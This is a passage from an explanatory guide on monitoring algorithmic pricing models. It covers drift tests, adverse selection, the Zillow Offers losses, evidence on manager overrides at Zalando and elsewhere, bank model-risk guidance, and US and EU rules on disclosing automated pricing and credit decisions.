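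### A changed mix or a changed relationship

A model that was right when the firm trained it can become wrong because something has changed since then, which is called drift. Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich (2025) distinguish two kinds in *Model Monitoring*. In virtual drift, the mix of cases changes but similar cases still behave as they did. In real concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes.

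A change in the mix of vans can cause losses even when the forecasts are accurate. Suppose the firm's customers put off replacing their vans, so the vans on renewed contracts are older. The model accounts for their age and correctly forecasts that 150 will need repairs. The actual-to-expected ratio is 1.00, yet the firm loses $21,000. The optimizer proposed $350 for these vans, but the 10% limit held the price at $319. That limit caused the loss, so replacing the model would not help.

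If a manufacturer switches to a cheaper part, vans of the same age and mileage will break down more often than before. The relationship between age, mileage and breakdowns has then changed, and the ratio will rise above 1.

The two can be hard to separate in practice. As Brauer and colleagues note, a changed mix can also make forecasts worse if the cases that become more common were too rare in the training data.

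To detect a changed relationship, they propose testing the ranking of the forecasts first and then their level. For the ranking test, the analyst sorts customers from the highest forecast to the lowest and plots the running total of their claims. If the ranking is good, the top 10% of customers will account for much more than 10% of the claims. The Gini score is the area between this curve and the straight line that a random order would give, divided by the same area for a perfect order. A random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1.

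The analyst then compares this year's score with scores from an earlier period, using customers the model was not trained on:

z = (Gini score this year − average earlier score) / standard deviation of the earlier score

Drawing many random samples from the earlier data gives the average and the standard deviation. A z of −1 means the ranking is one standard deviation worse than the earlier average.

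If the ranking still holds, the analyst tests calibration, first for the whole book and then at each level of forecast. A model's forecasts can be 10% too low for every customer, which leaves the ranking unchanged, or too low only for certain price groups. If they are too low by the same percentage for everyone, a simple adjustment to all the forecasts may be enough.

Brauer and colleagues tried the tests on French car insurance policies with simulated claims, so they knew whether anything had really changed. The table shows p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed, so a small value suggests drift.

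| What they changed | Ranking | Overall level | Level within price groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| All claim rates up 10% | 0.72 | below 0.001 | 0.29 |
| Older drivers' rates up slightly | 0.20 | – | – |
| Older drivers' rates up moderately | 0.02 | – | – |
| Older drivers' rates up sharply | 0.02 | – | – |

The tests correctly identified the 10% rise as a problem of overall level. They were less good at detecting the slight change among older drivers, which raised the claim rate of a 60-year-old by 15%. The ranking test would have missed this change at the usual 5% significance level, even with 67,801 policies.

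A small firm will learn much less from a ranking test. In the same data, the Gini score was only about 0.29, and its standard deviation was about 0.01 with 67,801 policies but 0.14 with 500. The van firm would have to combine several years of contracts to get a useful result. Even a good model can score this low. The model that had generated the claims scored 0.291, because most of the difference between one driver's claims and another's is luck.

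Brauer and colleagues consider the 5% level too strict for monitoring, because a false alarm leads only to a review while a missed fault keeps losing money. They suggest that a 32% level, which corresponds to a change of one standard deviation, may suit some firms better, but they decline to recommend one level for all firms. At 32%, a firm with 20 sound models should expect about six false alarms per round of testing, so this works only if the first review is quick.

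Changes in record-keeping can also set off the alarm. Insurers often split one customer's year into several shorter records. When the researchers did this, the Gini score fell from 0.289 to 0.277, about one standard deviation, although neither the model nor the customers had changed. The researchers recommend combining each customer's records before testing.

Even a good test finds a fault late. A firm that updates its model yearly receives complete data for 2024 during 2025 and uses them to decide on the model for 2026, so a fault that appeared in January 2024 could affect prices for two years.

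### When customers choose the mistakes

A model can pass all these tests on past quotes and still lose money on the contracts the firm sells, because customers mainly accept quotes that are too low. This adverse selection happens even if customers know nothing about the firm's costs and only compare prices.

Suppose several equal sellers quote for each van. Their cost estimates are correct on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of $20. They all add the same margin, and the customer takes the lowest price.

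| Sellers | Average underpricing by the cheapest | What is left of a $39 margin | Actual repairs where the model forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $39 | 120 |
| 2 | $11 | $28 | 126 |
| 5 | $23 | $16 | 132 |

No seller's model is biased. If a seller could follow every van it quoted for, it would find that its errors averaged zero. But it mostly wins the vans for which it guessed too low, and with more competitors it has to guess even lower to win.

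With two sellers, the firm should expect six extra repairs a year, which is far too few to distinguish from luck, and even a ten-year total would leave some doubt. The firm can look for the cause more directly by recording competitors' prices where it can get them. If the actual-to-expected ratio is highest on the contracts where the firm undercut its rivals most, adverse selection is a likely cause.

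Customers with private information make the problem worse. A price of $319 will appeal more to the owner of a van with a noisy gearbox than to the owner of a van with a quiet one, even when no other seller is involved.

The acceptance rate, the share of quotes that customers accept, gives a much earlier warning than claims do. The optimizer forecasts that 45.5% of customers will buy at $319, or 182 out of 400. If 240 buy, that is nearly six standard deviations above the forecast, and the firm can know it within weeks. The reason may be harmless, such as a rival closing down, but before selling more, the manager should ask why so many more customers are buying than forecast.

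### What happened at Zillow Offers

Zillow had most of these problems at once. In 2018 it began buying homes through Zillow Offers, which made light repairs and resold them. Gudigantala and Mehrotra (2024), in *When Strength Turns Into Weakness*, report that it bought 686 homes in its first year. Rich Barton became chief executive in February 2019 and set a goal of $20 billion in yearly revenue within three to five years, which would have required buying about 15,000 homes a quarter. Zillow bought 6,512 homes in 2019 and 4,162 in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted its buying.

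The plan required accurate forecasts of what a home would sell for three to six months later. Zillow already published an estimate of every home's value, the Zestimate, and Bloomberg Businessweek gives its median error as 2% for homes on the market and 6.9% for others. But as Gudigantala and Mehrotra explain, Zillow measured that error by comparing the Zestimate with the sale price on the day of the sale. A low error on that test was little evidence that Zillow could forecast prices months ahead.

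Zillow's first sign of trouble was an unexpectedly large profit. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Parker and Putzier, 2021), reports that profits on home sales in early 2021 were more than twice what the company had expected. Zillow had aimed to make no more than 2% on a home, so that sellers would not feel cheated. Prices were rising faster than its model had forecast. To their credit, the executives treated the unexpected profit as a problem. They were also far behind their target for purchases, and a senior manager told colleagues that the situation was "code red."

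Zillow responded by raising its offers, an effort it named Project Ketchup because it wanted to catch up with its rival Opendoor. Parker and Putzier describe automatic additions to the price, one of which could be as much as 7%. More than 100 analysts checked the algorithm's figures against comparable sales, but the system now raised the prices they suggested. According to Gudigantala and Mehrotra, Zillow also stopped its pricing experts from changing the algorithm's estimates and asked them to stop questioning those estimates. Employees who complained that the company was overpaying got little response or were told that the model was working as intended.

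| 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | 3,805 | 2,086 |
| Third quarter | 9,680 | 3,032 |

Sellers responded immediately. According to Inman, one anonymous employee in southern California told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. On the November earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) put the company-wide share at about 10% of serious sellers, so the two figures may count different things. But purchases more than doubled in each of two successive quarters, while the competitor Redfin had been making more cautious offers since March. Because Zillow had wanted more sellers to accept, it was harder to recognize their enthusiasm as a warning.

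Other measures were slower or less clear. Bloomberg Businessweek found that the homes Zillow sold in March had taken a median of about 50 days to sell, and that the figure had risen to 84 by October. Zillow's average profit per home stayed positive into the third quarter, but Gudigantala and Mehrotra point out that this counted only homes it had sold. The figure left out thousands of unsold homes. In Phoenix, the median price Zillow paid rose from $351,000 in May to $475,000 in September, though some of that increase could be because it bought larger homes.

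By October, two-thirds of the Zillow listings that KeyBanc Capital Markets examined were priced below what the company had paid. On November 2, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to take over. The division lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter.

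A single sale is little evidence of how well Zillow priced homes. Lambert (2022), in *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*, describes a house near Cincinnati that its owners had listed for $338,500. Zillow bought it for $350,000, listed it for $366,000 and sold it for $329,000 three months later. A careful buyer could also lose $21,000 on one house, but Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% across all its fourth-quarter sales, after making 5.76% in the second quarter. Something must have affected most of the homes together, and people still disagree about what it was.

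Barton blamed forecasting, telling investors that "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible" (quoted in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout*, 2021). The model had been wrong in both directions within a few months, and he argued that it would be naive to expect no more such shocks. A larger business would have had more money at risk in each shock, as the van firm would in a hard winter if it had sold more contracts.

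The forecasts can't fully explain the losses, because Zillow added to the prices they implied. On a home that received the full 7%, the addition was about as large as the loss Zillow later expected. Competitors also faced the same market. Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter, according to RISMedia, and Gudigantala and Mehrotra say that no rival had results as poor as Zillow's. They blame the rush to grow more than the algorithm. However, both Opendoor and Offerpad reported net losses for that quarter.

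Zillow also cut what it paid contractors for repairs, and many of them put its jobs last or turned them down. Zillow then held homes for longer, which added to its costs and left more time for prices to fall.

Adverse selection offers another explanation. In an interview for *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), the Stanford economist Amit Seru says that an algorithm can't account for everything that makes a home pleasant or unpleasant to live in. If the company offers an average price, owners of the worse homes accept and owners of the better ones refuse. Seru thinks Zillow made this worse by buying unusual homes, which are harder to value. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni says in GeekWire that rising prices had hidden the problem for years, because Zillow could overpay a little and still sell at a profit a few weeks later. Etzioni had once advised Zillow but used no inside information, and he says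 that outsiders can't confirm the explanation without data on individual purchases.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarizes the claims of investors who sued Zillow. They alleged that the company had attributed its growing purchases to better pricing models and strong demand without mentioning the additions. These allegations are not findings. Zillow's lawyers, Morrison, Milstead and colleagues (2026), answered in *Reply Brief for Petitioners* that the manual adjustments were a way to react to volatile prices. They said the models had improved, but too little to make the business viable.

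An analyst could settle much of this with Zillow's records. For each home, the analyst would need the algorithm's forecast, the analysts' figure, the addition, the final offer and the eventual sale price. If the forecasts were close to the sale prices, the additions caused most of the loss. If the forecasts were too high before the additions, the analyst could check forecasts for similar homes that Zillow did not buy against their sale prices. If those forecasts were also too high, the market forecast was probably at fault. If forecasts were too high only for the homes Zillow bought, adverse selection was the likely cause.

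The public may never see that analysis. The Supreme Court declined on October 5, 2026, to hear Zillow's appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay investors $212.5 million, according to *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit...* (Bishop, 2026). If the settlement receives court approval, the case will end without a trial.

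## Overriding, correcting or suspending the model

A manager who distrusts the $319 price can change that one price. After losing $21,000 on its van contracts, the firm may also want to correct the forecasts for some or all of its vans, retrain the model, or stop using it. Bigger remedies change more prices and need more evidence, so a firm should start with the smallest one that would fix the fault it found.

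### Five remedies

| Remedy | What justifies it | Who decides | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one price | A fact about this case that the model lacks | The manager | It ends with the quote |
| Adjust a segment | Losses far above forecast in one group, while other groups match their forecasts | The head of pricing, using an analyst's figures | An expiry date |
| Recalibrate all forecasts | Forecasts that are wrong by about the same percentage everywhere | The model's owner, after an independent check | Restore the old level |
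| Refit the model | Forecasts that no longer rank cases well | The model's owner, after an independent check | Switch back to the old version |
| Suspend the model | Absurd prices, or expected losses that no smaller remedy would stop | Anyone on the pricing desk if prices are absurd, otherwise a senior manager | Restart on a small share of quotes |

Segment adjustments are quick to make but often stay in place after they are no longer needed. Suppose city vans break down 1.5 times as often as forecast, so the firm multiplies their forecasts by 1.5. When it retrains the model a year later, the new version may learn the higher rate from the claims, and the multiplier then raises the forecast a second time. If adjustments expire after about six months, somebody has to check whether the firm still needs them.

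Recalibrating changes the level of the forecasts but keeps their order. For example, multiplying them all by 1.1 turns 12% into 13.2% and 20% into 22%. Refitting retrains the model on newer data, perhaps with different inputs, and can move any price in either direction. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the FDIC, a US bank regulator, adopted in 2017, recommends comparing the old and new versions' forecasts with actual outcomes. If the new version does no better, it needs more work before it replaces the old one.

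Some malfunctions are obvious without statistics. When software puts thousands of products on sale for £0.01, as in the case Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe, whoever notices should be able to stop it at once and explain afterward.

A firm can suspend a model only if it has another way to set prices. The van firm could charge the average repair cost per contract over the past three years, plus $40 for expenses and a $50 margin. Prices would then be too high for new vans and too low for old ones, so this should be a short-term measure. Meanwhile, the firm can keep running the suspended model without using its forecasts for pricing, so that an analyst can check them against new claims before the model is reinstated.

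### A broken leg or a hunch

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic reason for an override. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. A "broken leg" now means a decisive fact that a model lacks.

Suppose the manager knows that a garage replaced the van's troublesome part last month. The model uses only age and mileage, so it still forecasts a 12% chance of the repair, although the true chance may be 2%. At 2%, charging $310 instead of $319 would earn the firm about $6 more per quote.

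Many overrides have weaker grounds, such as a manager's hunch that a price should go up because the last van of that make broke down. Fildes and Goodwin, who study how companies adjust computer forecasts of demand, note that staff may be acting on real information from sales and marketing, but may also be reacting to a large error in the last forecast or may simply be optimistic.

To tell the two apart, the manager can first ask whether somebody else could check the fact. A garage invoice can confirm a new part, but there is no way to check that a customer "seems careful". The manager should also ask whether the model already uses the fact, perhaps through another input. If the model already accounts for a van's age, raising the price because old vans break down counts its age twice.

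The fact must also make enough difference to justify an override. Lowering the price from $319 to $310 pays only if the true chance of a repair is below about 9%, so evidence that it is 11% is not enough, even if that evidence is sound.

Managers may also notice facts selectively. The FDIC guidance warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that favor them. A salesperson on commission will probably hear about a new gearbox but may not ask about a noisy one. If the log shows that the facts a manager cites for overriding the model nearly always justify a discount, someone should review the cases where the facts supported a higher price.

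Managers should rarely know a decisive fact that the model lacks. If they report a recently replaced part on one quote in ten, the firm should add the date of the last replacement to the model's inputs.

A log of reasons makes such patterns visible. The researcher Sedatole told CFO Dive about a chemical company that split its sales forecast into one part for regular customers, whose orders were fairly predictable, and another for sales that depended on events such as droughts or pest outbreaks. Sales managers kept logs of unusual events. The van firm could likewise ask for one checkable fact with every override and later compare it with what happened to the van.

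### Zalando's two experiments

Huelden and colleagues report that overrides accounted for about 15% of Zalando's revenue but only 7% of its profit. Category managers may have chosen products that were already selling poorly, so this gap doesn't show that the overrides were bad. To measure the overrides' effect, Zalando blocked them on randomly chosen groups of products and compared those groups with the rest. It kept similar products in the same group so that shoppers switching between similar boots, for example, would distort the comparison less.

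To identify overrides that were likely to be poor, Zalando first used its forecasts to predict the profit margin at the automated price and at the manager's price, then ranked the overrides by the difference. To limit the risk to the business, the first experiment included only the half that ranked worst. It covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The category managers did not know about it, so they could not change their behavior in response.

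The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their quality. The table shows how blocking affected products for which managers had requested an override.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half only | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
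| Second experiment: worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +10% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Blocking every override did not significantly change profit, and blocking the half ranked better reduced it. The ranking was therefore useful, even though it came from the same forecasts that the managers had overruled. It also worked within the first experiment, where blocking the overrides ranked worst raised profit the most.

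Another firm should not expect a gain of 237%, because profit on those products was small to begin with, since one half was making money and the other was losing it. The second experiment found a much smaller gain from blocking poor overrides, which could have been due to chance. Both experiments were also short. A coat that doesn't sell at the higher price may need a deeper discount later, which two weeks of results would not show.

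The researchers think the poor overrides came partly from overconfidence and partly from applying one discount in every country. They attribute the good ones to the fact that Zalando's safety limits keep the software away from sudden or very large price cuts. When a manager proposes a cut beyond those limits and the forecast also predicts more profit, the manager's opinion makes the cut less risky. In the van firm, the equivalent would be a manager who knows that a customer will accept $330 and asks for an exception to the 10% limit.

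A firm can use the same kind of prediction to decide which overrides need review. With a 12% forecast, charging $310 instead of $319 lowers expected profit by about $2.70 a quote, and charging $290 lowers it by at least $7.70. The van firm could let managers make any override predicted to cost less than $5 on their own and ask a colleague to review the rest.

The system should not automatically block overrides with a high predicted cost, because the prediction leaves out information that only the manager has. If the garage has replaced the part, the analyst can enter 2% instead of 12%, and the predicted cost of charging $310 becomes a gain. When the predicted cost is high, the manager should have to produce the invoice.

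### Overrides in other trades

Unrestricted overrides have lost money elsewhere too. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule software that decided which parts to stop stocking. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Profitability fell for mature and declining products but rose for products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that newer products have a shorter sales history, so merchants are more likely to know something about them that isn't in the data.

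*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports the opposite overall result from an experiment at a spare parts chain. When merchants changed the forecasts that went into the inventory software, profitability rose by 4.92% compared with leaving the software alone. The two experiments concerned different decisions, so they don't prove that changing a forecast is better than changing the result. Still, changing the forecast is sensible when a manager has relevant information that the model lacks. The van manager knows about the new part but not how demand changes with price, so the manager can enter 2% and let the software calculate the best price, $310.

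The same paper warns that a better forecast does not always bring more profit. If the manager correctly lowers the van's forecast from 12% to 10%, the optimizer still proposes $330 and the customer still pays $319.

Zalando's managers could only cut prices, and Zara's tended to cut them too far, but managers at a pharmacy chain in China raised them too far. In September 2018, the chain let the managers of ten stores set the prices of 48 over-the-counter drugs within fixed ranges. The managers changed little for two months and then raised the prices of expensive drugs. Over the next two months, prices rose by an average of 5.7%, sales fell by 7.5%, and revenue also fell. The managers earned a commission on revenue, so they had no financial reason to reduce it.

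The losses were concentrated in stores with few competitors nearby and among less experienced managers. Experienced managers did not lose significant sales or revenue. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, people raised prices less when the screen showed demand information directly than when they had to click to see it. An override screen should therefore show expected sales at the new price beside the box where the manager types that price.

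Limiting the number of overrides may also help. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company that operates more than 59,000 vending machines. Software decided how much of each product to put in a machine. Some workers could not change its decisions, some could change them freely, and some could reduce the quantity of only two products per machine.

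| Workers' freedom | Inventory compared with no overrides | Sales compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| Two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

Workers chose better changes when they could make only two. The gains were largest for experienced workers and for products with growing sales, which fits the result at the car parts retailer. A van manager with forty quotes to approve might be allowed three overrides a morning. Corrections based on verified facts should not count towards this limit, or the fourth van with a new gearbox will get the wrong price.

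*Against Your Better Judgment?* also recommends limiting adjustments to statistical forecasts, based on four case studies and a survey of 149 forecasters. But managers may resist the software if a firm forbids overrides. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, participants were more willing to adopt a pricing algorithm when they could override it.

A firm can also build its staff's judgment into software. Huelden and colleagues describe an experiment on sales between businesses, in which Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a model of how salespeople had priced in the past. The model's recommendations increased profits. It learned from the salespeople's own decisions, so it probably helped by applying their judgment more consistently than they did.

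### Recommendations that exaggerate

Managers are sometimes right to give the advice less weight. Garcia and colleagues found that the company advising nine hotels had a reason to exaggerate the price changes it recommended. Both the company and the hotels benefit from higher profits, but only the managers spend time changing prices. Managers often ignore small changes, so the company can get them to act sooner by recommending larger ones.

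The researchers estimate that the recommended price changes were about 1.2 times as large as they should have been, with estimates for individual hotels ranging from 1.05 to 1.5. If the best price for a room rises from $100 to $110, the software would recommend $112. Managers who entered their own prices changed them by only 0.72% on average for each 1% change in the recommendation. Most managers copied the recommendation, so their price changes were too large by the same factor.

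Garcia and colleagues also used their model of the hotels to estimate what would happen if the software set every price. Compared with never changing prices, the current arrangement reduced losses from mispricing by 1% to 2%, and full automation would reduce them by 4% to 36%. About 80% of the improvement would come from changing prices more often, and 10% from removing the exaggeration. These figures are model estimates, and no hotel in the study tried full automation.

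The estimates also suggest that the managers could have drawn on very precise information about the right price but rarely took the time. A hotel could let the software make routine changes and save the manager's time for nights when the manager has information to add, such as a recent call from a wedding party. The hotel should also ask its vendor whether the software recommends the same price it would set on its own.

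### What the model learns from overrides

Overriding one price today may also change other prices later if the model learns from sales. The consultancy CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarizes an analysis of this problem by Maxime Cohen and co-authors. They find that managers and software together can do better than either alone if the managers' judgment differs enough for the software to learn from it and is not so biased that it cancels the software's advantage.

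According to the summary, the timing of an override matters most. Early overrides are valuable because they help the software learn. When the van firm starts covering electric vans, it has almost no sales data, and a manager who charges some customers $300 and others $340 provides evidence of how demand responds to price. After thousands of quotes, one more unusual price adds little information, so a late override is worthwhile only if it corrects an error, such as a demand forecast that still includes a rival that has closed.

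Overrides can also make the model's predictions wrong. Suppose a manager charges $350 only to customers who have already said they want to renew, and 70% of them buy. If the firm has no other sales data at $350, the model will predict that 70% of all customers would buy at that price. The optimizer will then calculate expected earnings of $49 a quote at $350 and propose that price for everyone. But only 26% of ordinary customers would buy, so the firm would earn $18.20 a quote from them, less than the $20 it could earn at $330.

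Miroshnichenko represents the approval of rental prices as follows:

price charged = the recommended price with probability p(x), or the manager's own price with probability 1 − p(x)

Here x stands for the situation, such as the season and how full the competitors are. The software has full control if p is always 1, and the manager does if p is always 0. Between these extremes, p can vary with x, which affects what the software can learn. If managers nearly always override the software on holiday weekends, it will collect almost no evidence about how its holiday prices would have performed.

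The firm should therefore store the recommended price, the price charged, and the reason for any difference. An analyst can then leave out sales that would mislead the model or add the missing fact as an input. The firm can also keep the automated price for a small random share of override requests, excluding requests based on verified facts. This provides data the model would otherwise lack and, as at Zalando, shows whether the overrides are worth making.

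Good overrides can hide a fault in the model as well. If managers turn away every van with a noisy gearbox, 12% of the remaining vans may break down, as forecast, even though the model underestimates breakdowns across all the vans it assesses. The firm might then decide that it no longer needs the managers' checks, remove them and start losing money. Under the FDIC guidance, banks should track how overrides perform and treat a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, as a sign that the model probably needs revision.

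### Who is able to challenge a model

US bank regulators call the kind of questioning that a doubtful model needs "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. These experts need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organization to make changes happen.

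In a small firm, one person rarely has the knowledge, independence and power needed to challenge the model. The van manager knows the trade but can't check the statistics. The analyst who built the model can check them but would be judging their own work. An outside actuary may have the knowledge and independence but no power to change anything. The firm could hire the actuary for a few days and have a director promise in advance to act on the findings or explain in writing why not, a promise that employees at Zillow who said the company was overpaying did not have.

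The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC jointly issued the revised guidance on April 17, 2026. It replaces the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. The new text omits the advice on tracking overrides, although that advice is still sound. For models that stop performing as expected, the new guidance suggests remedies similar to those above, including recalibration, redevelopment and "overlays", which are corrections that people add to a model's output.

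The new guidance is not binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow the guidance, which is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. In a bank, it would cover something like the van firm's forecast model but not the firm's 10% limit, even though the limit can lose just as much money.

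It also excludes AI agents and generative AI, such as language models. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a separate framework on November 4 to help bank examiners evaluate these systems. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) confirms that the April principles still apply to other models and advises matching controls to the harm a system could do, however sophisticated it is. By that standard, a simple agent that can change prices by itself may need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts explanations.

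None of this guidance applies to a firm that sells repair contracts, but the three requirements for effective challenge cost nothing to borrow.

### The van book at 150 repairs

With 150 repairs against a forecast of 120, there is about a 30% chance that the true average repair rate is 15% rather than 12%. The firm has to decide whether to keep selling while it investigates.

At $319, a new contract earns an average of $39 if the rate is 12% and loses $21 if it is 15%. With a 30% chance of the higher rate, the expected margin is 0.7 × $39 − 0.3 × $21 = $21, so the firm should keep selling. Stopping would be better only if the chance of the higher rate were above 65%. If vans broke down independently, the same 150 repairs would imply an 86% chance of the higher rate, and the firm should then stop selling at $319 until it knew more.

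The manager should then ask the model's owners these questions, starting with the quickest to answer. The answers are examples of what would settle each question.

| Question | Answer that would settle it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Did we count each repair once? | 20 of the 150 are duplicate invoices | Correct the records and keep the model. With 130 repairs, the book made $19,000 |
| Is 120 the forecast for the vans we actually sold? | No, it came from the budget. We sold older vans, and their forecasts add up to 150 | Keep the model and review the 10% limit |
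| Did other books have the same problem? | Yes, repairs to trucks and forklifts also rose by about 25% in the cold months and then returned to normal | Keep the model and check that the margin can cover such winters |
| How did contracts with overrides do? | They had 54 repairs against a forecast of 24. The rest had 96, as forecast | Keep the model and restrict overrides |
| Did more customers accept than we forecast? | Yes, mostly where we undercut our rivals, and those vans account for the extra repairs | Limit sales at those prices and adjust that segment |
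| Is the excess in one group? | City vans had 78 repairs against a forecast of 48. Highway vans had 72, as forecast | Adjust the forecasts for city vans |
| Is the excess similar at every level of forecast? | Yes, about 25% at each level, and newer contracts show the same | Recalibrate all forecasts |
| Do the vans with the highest forecasts still break down most often? | No, the ranking is much worse than in earlier years | Refit the model and use simpler prices until the new version passes its tests |

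If the owners can't reproduce the original forecasts or say which data they used, the firm can't find the fault. The firm should suspend the model for new quotes and use its fallback prices.

If the 150 repairs are the only evidence, a recalibration should raise every forecast by about 8%, because the best estimate of the true rate is 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 15% = 12.9%. The full 25% increase makes sense only if the newer contracts confirm it.

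Correcting the forecast may not stop the losses either, because the 10% limit would still cap the price at $319 for a customer who paid $290 last year. The firm would have to raise the limit for these renewals or stop offering them. City vans are worse. With 78 repairs in 400 contracts, the average contract costs $430, which is more than any of the optimizer's three prices.

The manager should ask for written answers by a fixed date, such as two weeks from now. The firm sells about 40 contracts in that time, so if the true rate is 15%, waiting will cost it about $800.

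## What the law requires firms to explain about prices

If a company that paid $290 last year asks why its price is now $319, the EU and US laws on algorithmic pricing do not require the seller to give a reason, because they protect individual people. Firms do not have to explain most shop prices either. A supermarket that charges every shopper $1.99 for strawberries does not have to disclose that software chose the price, or explain why.

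Some laws require a firm to disclose that it used an algorithm, while others require it to explain a particular decision to the person affected. A standard notice is enough for disclosure, but the firm needs records of the individual case to explain a decision.

| Price or decision | Disclose the algorithm? | Explain the individual case? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail price that is the same for every shopper | No | No | – |
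| Price based on a New York consumer's personal data | Yes, with exceptions | No | November 10, 2025 |
| Refusal of credit in the US | No | Yes, the main reasons | The 1970s |
| Fully automated decision with a serious effect on a person in the EU | Yes | Yes, on request | May 25, 2018 |
| Credit score or life or health insurance price from a high-risk AI system in the EU | Yes | Yes, on request, if the effect is serious | Probably December 2, 2027 |

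### Disclosure in the United States

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires the companies it covers to tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the required wording: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." A shopper who reads this does not learn which data the company used or whether other people pay less.

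Nordqvist distinguishes personalized pricing from dynamic pricing, in which prices change with demand, stock or season. A hotel that raises its rates for everyone during a festival is using dynamic pricing, while the strawberry prices that varied with a shopper's age, income and family were personalized.

It would be less obvious whether the van firm needed the notice if it also sold its contract to private van owners in New York. Its 10% limit depends on what each customer paid last year, so the price uses that person's data even when the limit lowers the price. The firm should ask a lawyer. To answer the lawyer's questions, the manager will need a list of every input linked to a customer, including those that only the optimizer or a pricing rule uses.

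On August 19, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy on personalized pricing. The FTC defines the practice as using personal data to set a price at what the company believes an individual is willing to spend. A repair price would fit that definition if the optimizer had raised it because the customer rarely compares offers, but not if it were based only on expected costs.

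The FTC's proposal would require businesses to disclose more than New York does. According to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026), it applies where consumers reasonably expect prices not to depend on their personal data. The business should then disclose that the price is personalized, on what basis, and from what types of data. A sentence such as "We set this price using your location and past purchases to estimate what you would pay" might be enough, though it would not explain why one customer pays $12 and another $10.

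The proposal describes how the FTC intends to apply the existing law against unfair or deceptive practices. It is not a rule and bans nothing, as PPC Land's *Retailers face FTC enforcement over undisclosed personalized pricing* points out. The agency extended the deadline for public comments to September 25, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

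Some business groups recommend doing more than the law requires. PYMNTS's *The Conference Board Says CEOs Should Be Prepared to Defend Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reports that the Conference Board, a business research organization, advises companies to be ready to explain plainly why they use algorithmic pricing.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to explain individual decisions for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender usually has 30 days to respond. "You did not reach our minimum score" is too vague as a reason, but "several late payments in the past year" is specific. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision.

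The law requires firms to explain refusals more than prices. Suppose somebody applies for a loan at 8% and the lender offers 11% instead. Under Regulation B, the lender has to give reasons only if the applicant turns the offer down, because an accepted offer doesn't count as a refusal. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, generally requires lenders either to notify consumers who get clearly worse terms because of a credit report or to give them their credit scores.

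The reasons a lender gives for a refusal must describe what it actually considered. Caraker and colleagues found that retraining a model can change the main reason for a refusal, so a lender that explains a January refusal with a model it installed in March may give the wrong reason.

### Automated decisions about people in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The firm must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

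Few prices affect anyone that seriously. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the example of a price so high that it effectively prevents someone from buying a product. An extra €2 on a pair of boots would not qualify, but an unaffordable health insurance premium might.

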